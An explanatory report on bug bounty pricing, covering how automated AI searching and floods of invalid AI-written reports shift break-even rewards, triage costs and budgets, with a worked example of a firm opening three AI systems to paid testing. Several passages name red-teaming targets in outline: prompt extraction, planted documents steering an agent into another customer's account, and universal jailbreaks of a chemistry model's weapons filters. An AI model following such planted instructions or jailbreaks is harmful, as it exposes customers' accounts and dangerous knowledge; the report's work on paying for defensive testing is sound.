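Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million* explains that the revised programme targets flaws that automated tools struggle to detect.

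By March 2026, the Chrome team had received more bug reports than in the whole of 2025, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). It therefore changed its bounty programme to favour reports that its automated systems can process and that add to what its own staff and tools find. Those tools find many flaws, and Google fixed 1,072 security flaws in Chrome versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined.

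A company has less reason to buy a report of a flaw it would soon have found itself, because the report prevents less harm, even if the flaw is just as dangerous. As an invented example, suppose early warning of a flaw is worth $5,000 to Google when nobody else would notice it. If Google's tools have a 90% chance of catching the flaw before anyone can exploit it, the report is worth only $500.

Google pays both groups of researchers for the part of the work that it can't yet do cheaply itself. It strongly encourages Android researchers to include a proposed repair, but it wants Chrome researchers to send a short report with a working demonstration, because its own tools can now explain the bug and suggest a fix.

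Google's total bounty payments still rose, from just under $12 million across all its programmes in 2024 to $17.1 million in 2025, and it expects to pay more in 2026. Total payments can rise even when prices for routine findings fall, if the number of findings grows or more of the money goes to rare, difficult ones.

Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through the open-source programme that Wang and colleagues used for comparison on 1 October 2026, because automated reports had risen sharply and "the vast majority" were invalid, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). Google promised an update in early 2027. Wang and colleagues chose this programme because Google had not raised its rewards, so higher pay is unlikely to have caused the increase. The more likely cause is that writing a report now takes almost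 no effort. Intel has also suspended a programme that paid up to $100,000 per flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*, but it hasn't confirmed that automated reports were the reason.

### Fewer hours, more duplicates

Automated searching cuts the hours a search takes, which lowers the reward a researcher needs to break even. But it also lets many people run the same search, so more of them find the same flaw and only the first gets paid, which raises the reward each researcher needs.

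The figures below are assumptions, like those in the base case. An automated search takes 2 hours of a researcher's time instead of 20, so it costs $120 at $60 an hour.

| Search | Cost | Chance of a payable finding | Break-even reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | $1,200 | 25% | $4,800 |
| Automated, few rivals | $120 | 25% | $480 |
| Automated, many rivals | $120 | 5% | $2,400 |
| Automated, many rivals, plus $60 in model fees | $180 | 5% | $3,600 |
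| By hand, against many automated rivals | $1,200 | 5% | $24,000 |

A 5% chance is plausible. If a tool finds a flaw in half of its runs and twenty people run it on the same asset, someone will almost certainly find the flaw, but each person has only about a 5% chance of reporting it first. Without model fees, automation lowers the break-even reward as long as the chance of a payable finding is above 2.5%.

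The last row matters most for a programme's future. Someone who searches by hand for flaws a tool can also find would need $24,000 per finding, which hardly any programme would pay. These people have to buy the tools, look for flaws the tools miss, or leave.

Michael Skelton of Bugcrowd describes the same change in comments that Sophos published. Skilled researchers find one way around an application's permission checks, then use AI to look for the same weakness across all of a customer's systems. Flaws of this kind can now surface within hours or days instead of years. Researchers may report a new programme's easy findings in its first week, when this used to take months.

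### The cost of checking reports

When searches are cheap, reports are cheap to produce too, and the programme has to check them all. Pesoli and colleagues argue that AI has moved the bottleneck from finding flaws to validating and repairing them. In their model, the cost of an accepted finding includes the work on every candidate that turned out to be wrong. At its simplest, the checking cost per valid finding is c / v, where c is the cost of checking one report and v is the share of reports that are valid.

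Suppose checking a report costs $150 and 5% of reports are valid. The programme then spends $3,000 on checking for each valid finding, before paying the reward. With rewards from HackerOne's higher table, a high-severity finding would cost $8,000 in total instead of $5,000, and a low-severity one $3,500 instead of $500.

The actual cost of checking reports varies widely. Sophos has paid for 1,343 of the 7,091 reports it has received since 2017, or about 19%, and at that rate the assumed $150 per report comes to about $790 per paid finding. Google says that a person used to take from 5 minutes to 30 or more to check a Chrome report. At $100 an hour, 5 to 30 minutes costs about $8 to $50, or $167 to $1,000 per valid finding if only 5% of reports are valid. A convincing fake can take far longer to check. Sophos engineers spent part of a weekend trying to reproduce one reported flaw before they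 realised that someone had invented it.

Triage costs reduce what a programme can afford to pay honest researchers. If a valid finding is worth $6,000 to an organisation and checking costs $3,000 per valid finding, $3,000 is left for the reward. At a 20% valid rate, checking costs fall to $750 per valid finding, which leaves $5,250. An organisation that keeps out bad reports can therefore pay good researchers more without increasing its budget.

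Cutting rewards is a weak way to keep out guesses. They take so little effort that they are still worth sending after the reward is halved, while a researcher who planned a careful week-long search may not bother.

Charging for each report better separates accurate researchers from inaccurate ones. The team behind Firedancer, software for the Solana cryptocurrency network, began requiring researchers to destroy one unit of the currency for every report submitted for a reward, according to Felix Ng's article *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*. If the charge were $100, a researcher whose reports are valid 5% of the time would pay $2,000 per valid report, while one whose reports are valid 80% of the time would pay $125. But researchers also lose the money when someone else has already reported the same bug, which they can't always know.

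Platforms are trying other filters. HackerOne, whose report volume rose 22% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, has started verifying researchers' identities and using AI agents to close obvious spam and duplicates. HackenProof says AI handles 70% of its triage without human help. If automation reduced the assumed cost of a check from $150 to $15, the cost of triage would fall to $300 per valid finding, and this reason for cutting rewards would mostly disappear. Duplicates would still be a problem, because better triage doesn't make a researcher more likely to be the first to report a finding.

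### Should well-tested systems still pay more?

GitHub and Chrome are well-tested targets, and both now pay the public less for routine findings. This contradicts HackerOne's higher table, which raises payments at every severity level for a well-tested AI system. The reasoning behind the table can still hold, because testing raises the break-even reward when the remaining flaws take more hours to find or fewer searches uncover them. But if a tool can find a flaw in two hours, the saving in labour can outweigh the lower odds of success, so the break-even reward can fall. The buyer may also own the same tool.

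Rewards for the most difficult findings, where tools help less, have held steady or risen. Google raised its top Android rewards by half and left Chrome's maximum unchanged, and GitHub pays invited researchers the top of its old range. In Google's results from 2024, higher rewards brought in many more top-tier findings and exceptional reports but had a small and uncertain effect on the total. The rule therefore seems to hold for skilled researchers and difficult findings, but not for routine ones.

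Even this narrower version is open to doubt. GitHub's and Google's decisions in 2026 show what two companies did while reports were flooding in, but not whether it worked. They may have cut rewards only because so many people were offering routine findings that they could pay less. The elasticities come from 2024, before AI tools were in wide use, and supply may now respond differently to price. Someone with an automated tool can search ten times as many assets next month if the pay is high enough, which someone working by hand could not do.

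A large maximum also doesn't guarantee difficult findings. In 2025, Sophos offered up to $80,000 for a flaw in its Windows security product, but the most it paid for one was $2,000. Around 420 people took part in its programme that year and shared $59,400, an average of about $141 each. The product may be very hard to break, or the people who could break it may never have tried. Sophos still recommends rewarding chains of flaws, realistic attacks and new kinds of weakness over the number of bugs.

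A flaw's severity doesn't determine how hard it is to find, and a tool can find a critical one in an afternoon. The researcher would accept a small payment for it, but a criminal with the same tool could find it just as quickly, so the organisation shouldn't wait for a researcher to report it. Its best response is to run the tool itself, for perhaps $120 a search on the assumptions above, and reserve the large payments for flaws the tool misses. As tools improve, they will miss less, and a finding that justifies $20,000 this year may be routine the next.

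All of this evidence comes from ordinary software, where tools can often read the code, so applying it to AI systems is an inference. Machine-written prompts that get a chatbot to reveal its instructions resemble the routine findings whose price has fallen. A planted document that leads an AI agent through several steps to another customer's account is closer to the kind of finding that Google and GitHub still pay well for. An organisation whose AI assistant has already had months of testing has good reason to pay more for findings like the planted document, but little reason to pay more for the prompts.

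## Building one table from several adjustments

Many assets qualify for higher payments for more than one reason. For example, an AI assistant may have had months of testing and also need a paid account and test mailboxes. HackerOne recommends the same higher table whether an asset is well tested, hard to set up, or both. Under the break-even formula, however, an asset that is both needs a much larger reward than one that is only well tested or only hard to set up.

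### Adding and multiplying

Setup and extra hours each add to the cost of a search. A lower chance of a payable finding multiplies the reward needed, whatever the search costs. In the table below, prior testing halves the base case's 25% chance, hardening doubles the search to 40 hours, and a $1,200 setup serves only one search.

| What applies to the asset | Cost of a search | Chance of a payable finding | Break-even reward |
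|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base case) | $1,200 | 25% | $4,800 |
| Testing, setup or hardening alone | $1,200 or $2,400 | 12.5% or 25% | $9,600 |
| Setup and hardening | $3,600 | 25% | $14,400 |
| Testing and setup | $2,400 | 12.5% | $19,200 |
| All three | $3,600 | 12.5% | $28,800 |

In McCracken's post for Bugcrowd, an asset can move up the payment ranges for both testing and restricted access. A web application that goes from untested and open to moderately tested and restricted moves up two ranges, and its top payment rises from $2,500 to $6,500. That is a 2.6-fold increase, less than the fourfold increase in the table above.

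### When one step is enough

With the chances assumed earlier for GitHub's tables, a search earns about 2.4 times as much under HackerOne's higher table as under its base table. If the base payments were adequate to begin with, the higher payments are enough if the break-even reward doubles once, but not if it doubles twice.

HackerOne's single step can cover both prior testing and setup if researchers use the same setup repeatedly. If the chance of success is halved, a $1,200 setup that serves five searches gives a break-even reward of $11,520, which is 2.4 times the base case. Over 20 searches, the break-even reward falls to $10,080. The single step is therefore reasonable for an asset that the same people test for months, but it underpays anyone who searches only once.

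A single step is also simpler. Three yes-or-no adjustments produce eight possible tables, and staff would have to defend each asset's place among them. The inputs are rarely good enough to justify that much detail. If an organisation knows only that testing has cut the chance of success by between a third and two-thirds, its break-even reward could be anywhere from $7,200 to $14,400. It would usually do better to take one step for testing and supply the setup itself.

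### Counting one fact twice

Suppose a year of testing turns up 30 ways to plant instructions in an assistant's documents, and the company builds a filter that stops them. The success rate of searches falls from 25% to 12.5%. If the company doubles its payments because the assistant is well tested, then doubles them again because it is hardened, it will pay as though the rate had fallen to 6.25%. It will offer $19,200 when the break-even reward is $9,600.

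The company can avoid this by estimating the hours and the chance of success from recent searches, then using the formula once. Hardening needs a separate adjustment only for work those estimates leave out.

Adjustments can also partly offset each other. If vetting keeps out rivals and raises the chance of a payable finding from 12.5% to 20%, the break-even reward for the tested asset with a $1,200 setup cost drops from $19,200 to $12,000.

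### What the organisation should be willing to pay

Gal-Or and colleagues' equation for the vendor's best payment also combines testing and hardening, but in the opposite direction. Its subtracted term contains a / K. Hardening raises the cost of researchers' effort (a) and testing lowers the chance that a severe flaw remains (K), so each increases the other's effect.

The example below assumes five researchers, five criminals, a $100,000 loss if a criminal finds the flaw first, a $30,000 gain for that criminal, and no value for recognition. Effort costs the two groups the same.

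| Asset | Probability that a severe flaw remains | Effort cost weight | Best payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly tested | 50% | 2,000 | $29,000 |
| Better tested | 40% | 2,000 | $20,000 |
| Hardened | 50% | 3,000 | $11,000 |
| Both | 40% | 3,000 | None |

In Gal-Or and colleagues' equation, the payment always falls as researchers' effort costs rise, as long as criminals' effort stays within the model's scale of 0 to 1. Gal-Or and colleagues nonetheless call the effect ambiguous, because higher costs warrant more compensation but also make success less likely.

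The possible loss can outweigh all of these adjustments. If the loss were $200,000 instead of $100,000, the best payment for the asset that is both tested and hardened would be $47,500. We can't tell from the model what it takes to attract researchers, but this result is a good reason to estimate the loss before adding a second increase to a bounty table.

### One programme with three assets

Suppose a company that sells laboratory software opens three AI systems to testing. The first is a new support assistant that answers customers' questions and can read their support tickets. The second is an account assistant that can change passwords and permissions and has had a year of outside testing. The third is a chemistry model with filters meant to block help with making weapons, and only vetted people may test those filters.

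| Asset | Payment | Main reason | Cost to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support assistant | HackerOne's base table | Live customer data, ordinary controls | Flaws that staff can find in an afternoon |
| Account assistant | Higher table for critical and high findings, base table for the rest | Well tested, with a large possible loss | The backlog of known flaws |
| Chemistry model | $25,000 for each new universal jailbreak | About 100 hours of work per search | Usage charges and slow vetting |

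The support assistant needs no adjustment. Staff should spend a day attacking it before launch, and each researcher should get two test accounts.

The account assistant gets one increase for prior testing and none for hardening, because its filters came out of that testing. Medium and low payments stay at $750 and $200, below HackerOne's recommendation for a well-tested asset, because the company can find most routine flaws with its own tools. This lowers average earnings per search from $550 to $395, given the chances assumed earlier, so the company should check that researchers keep participating.

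A company can improve researchers' odds of earning a bounty by fixing known flaws. HackerOne also suggests that if a critical flaw is still unfixed after 90 days, a programme can treat another report of it as new or pay part of the bounty, such as half. This compensates researchers for the company's delay and gives it a financial reason to fix the flaw.

If a quarter of the 100-hour searches on the chemistry model succeed, researchers break even at a reward of $24,000. A $1,200 setup would raise that to $28,800, so the company provides free access and vets people quickly. The prize includes an extra $1,000 to compensate researchers for giving up the right to publish.

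The company also has to decide how many people to invite. Gal-Or and colleagues give a formula for the best number of researchers, n, when m criminals are expected to search:

n = [√(9m² − 10m + 1) − (m − 1)] / 4

With ten criminals, the formula gives about five researchers, and as the number of criminals grows, the result approaches half that number. Nobody knows how many criminals will try, so the formula is most useful as a warning against inviting everyone who qualifies. *Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes* reaches a similar conclusion from a different model. Even an unlimited crowd may miss a flaw unless some people search at no cost or for enjoyment, and a larger pool can lower the chance of finding it. Adding paid testers can make the programme more efficient, although it shrinks the crowd. The company could therefore hire one specialist by the hour alongside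 the prize.

Shared tools are another alternative to a larger prize. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes a model of the market for undisclosed flaws in which rewarding tools and techniques for finding flaws was a more efficient way to use up attackers' stockpiles. That market model was not about AI, but a test kit for the chemistry model would save participants from each repeating some of the same work.

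### When to raise payments

Intigriti's *How do I know I’m paying the right amount of bug bounty?* recommends reviewing rewards every six to twelve months. A review should not automatically lead to an increase. Good reasons to raise rewards include fewer new findings per active researcher after the company has cleared its backlog, a new tool that increases the harm an attacker could do, and severe flaws taking longer to find. An undated Bugcrowd post quotes Google giving the last reason when it raised its top reward for certain products by 50%.

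A growing number of participants is a weaker reason. The model in *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* includes cases in which a company should lower its reward as more cooperative researchers join, or raise it at some points and lower it at others.

### Expected rises and withheld findings

Researchers who expect bounties to rise may hold findings back. Suppose someone has a high-severity finding worth $2,000 under the base table and expects the asset to move to the higher table, where it would be worth $5,000. Waiting is worthwhile if they have more than a 40% chance of still being first to report it when the rise comes.

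If the daily chance of a rival report is 1%, about the highest that Atefi and colleagues found for Chromium, the researcher could profitably wait up to 91 days for a higher bounty. A criminal might find the flaw in that time. In a crowded programme with a 10% daily chance, the limit is about eight days. A company should therefore announce a rise on the day it takes effect and not publish a schedule of future rises.

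Schechter's reward rises over time and drops back to its starting level after each claim, so the design gives researchers a reason to wait before reporting. Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, treats this as an auction in which the buyer's price climbs until a seller accepts. If the reward grows by $20 a day and the daily risk of a rival report is 1%, it makes sense to report a flaw once the reward reaches $2,000. At a 0.1% risk, the researcher would wait for $20,000. A rising reward works poorly when few people can find the same flaw, which may be true of a hardened model with vetted access.

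Ozment adds that researchers could agree among themselves not to report below a certain price, and suggests keeping the number of participants secret to make such agreements harder to enforce. The company could also cheat by having an accomplice report a planted flaw to reset a large reward. Ozment sees a clear case for this kind of auction before a product's release but finds the case harder to judge afterwards. For a live assistant that handles customers' accounts, the delay alone is a strong reason not to use one.

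### Bonuses that end

Ozment also recommends a high reward at the start, because researchers only have to learn a product once and can then search it with less effort. For an AI asset that is laborious to set up, a launch bonus can help compensate researchers for their initial work without raising the payment for every later finding.

Time-limited bonuses also suit a new feature or an asset that gets few reports. Suppose the account assistant normally receives two high findings a year at $5,000 each. A permanent rise to $7,500 would add $5,000 a year even if it attracted no extra findings. A two-month bonus of the same size would add less than $1,000 on average if findings kept arriving at the old rate. If two findings arrived during those months, it would add $5,000 once. The bonus should start immediately and at no regular time of year, or researchers will save their findings for the next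 one.

A first-finder award ends when someone claims it. The company could offer an extra $3,000 for the first planted document that makes the account assistant change a stranger's permissions. HackerOne's AI guide recommends such awards for particular types of flaw, but HackerOne's maturity framework says first-find bonuses should be unexpected, so that researchers can't game the criteria. A surprise payment may encourage someone to return, but nobody will begin a search because of a payment they don't know about. If the company wants people to look for a specific attack, it should publish the award and define the result narrowly enough that only one report can qualify.

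### Reports already in the queue

A change to the table should apply only to reports filed after it takes effect. GitHub followed this rule when it cut its public payments in July 2026. But one researcher told The Register (2026) that HackerOne paid them $297, less than expected, because the amounts had changed after they submitted their report.

Cutting rewards for pending reports makes every future offer less valuable. If researchers see a 20% chance that the company will halve a $5,000 reward before paying it, the offer is worth $4,500 to them. Researchers with pending reports have already done the work, so they can't respond to the cut by doing less of it.

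Paying the old rate for reports made before a rise is also fair, since the researcher accepted that price, but it leaves people who reported promptly worse off than those who waited. A company that expects this to cause trouble can top up payments for reports from the 30 days before the rise, which would shorten any profitable wait by a month.

### The budget

The annual budget for a programme with fixed payments is the expected number of findings at each severity level times the payment for that level, summed across levels, plus the cost of checking reports and providing access. The figures below are invented and assume that checking a report on either assistant costs $150 and that 20% of reports are valid.

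| Asset | Expected findings | Rewards | Checking and access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support assistant | 1 critical, 4 high, 10 medium, 15 low | $23,500 | $22,500 | $46,000 |
| Account assistant | 1 critical, 2 high, 4 medium, 4 low | $23,800 | $8,250 | $32,050 |
| Chemistry model | 1.25 universal jailbreaks | $31,250 | $4,000 | $35,250 |
| All three | | $78,550 | $34,750 | $113,300 |

The chemistry model's figures assume five researchers, each with a 25% chance of success. Grading each person's submission costs $500 and access costs $300. The total excludes any platform fee.

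The $20,000 starting pool that Bugcrowd suggests would cover about a quarter of these rewards, which is less than the support assistant's share alone. Bugcrowd warns that a large scope will need substantially more. It calls having to top up the pool a good sign, rightly noting that the money has bought valuable findings. But a company that has to ask for more money midway through the year may delay payments or close the programme early.

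Average payouts also don't show the risk from large prizes. If the five researchers' results are independent, there is a 24% chance that nobody breaks the chemistry model and a 10% chance that at least three do, which would cost $75,000 or more. The company should keep a reserve for that cost or publish a limit on the number of prizes.

Raising payments can increase the number of findings as well as the price of each. By Wang and colleagues' figures, Google's monthly spending almost quadrupled after it raised rewards in 2024, although its average reward less than tripled. Checking costs can also rise. Gal-Or and colleagues warn in the 2026 version of their paper that poor or duplicate reports can make triage more expensive even when researchers find more flaws.

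A rising reward is easier to budget for because it resets after each claim. Ozment estimates the cost as the daily increase multiplied by the number of days, plus the starting reward multiplied by the number of flaws. With a $2,000 starting reward, a $20 daily increase and ten findings in a year, the company would pay at most $27,300, regardless of when the reports arrived.

Ozment also proposes that the company commit to running the auction until researchers have claimed a minimum sum or a minimum period has passed, with a third party holding the money. The same commitment would help an ordinary bounty programme with a high setup cost, because researchers are more willing to spend $1,200 on a setup if they know the programme will last long enough for several searches. If the laboratory software company can't fund all three assets for a year, it should open fewer of them.
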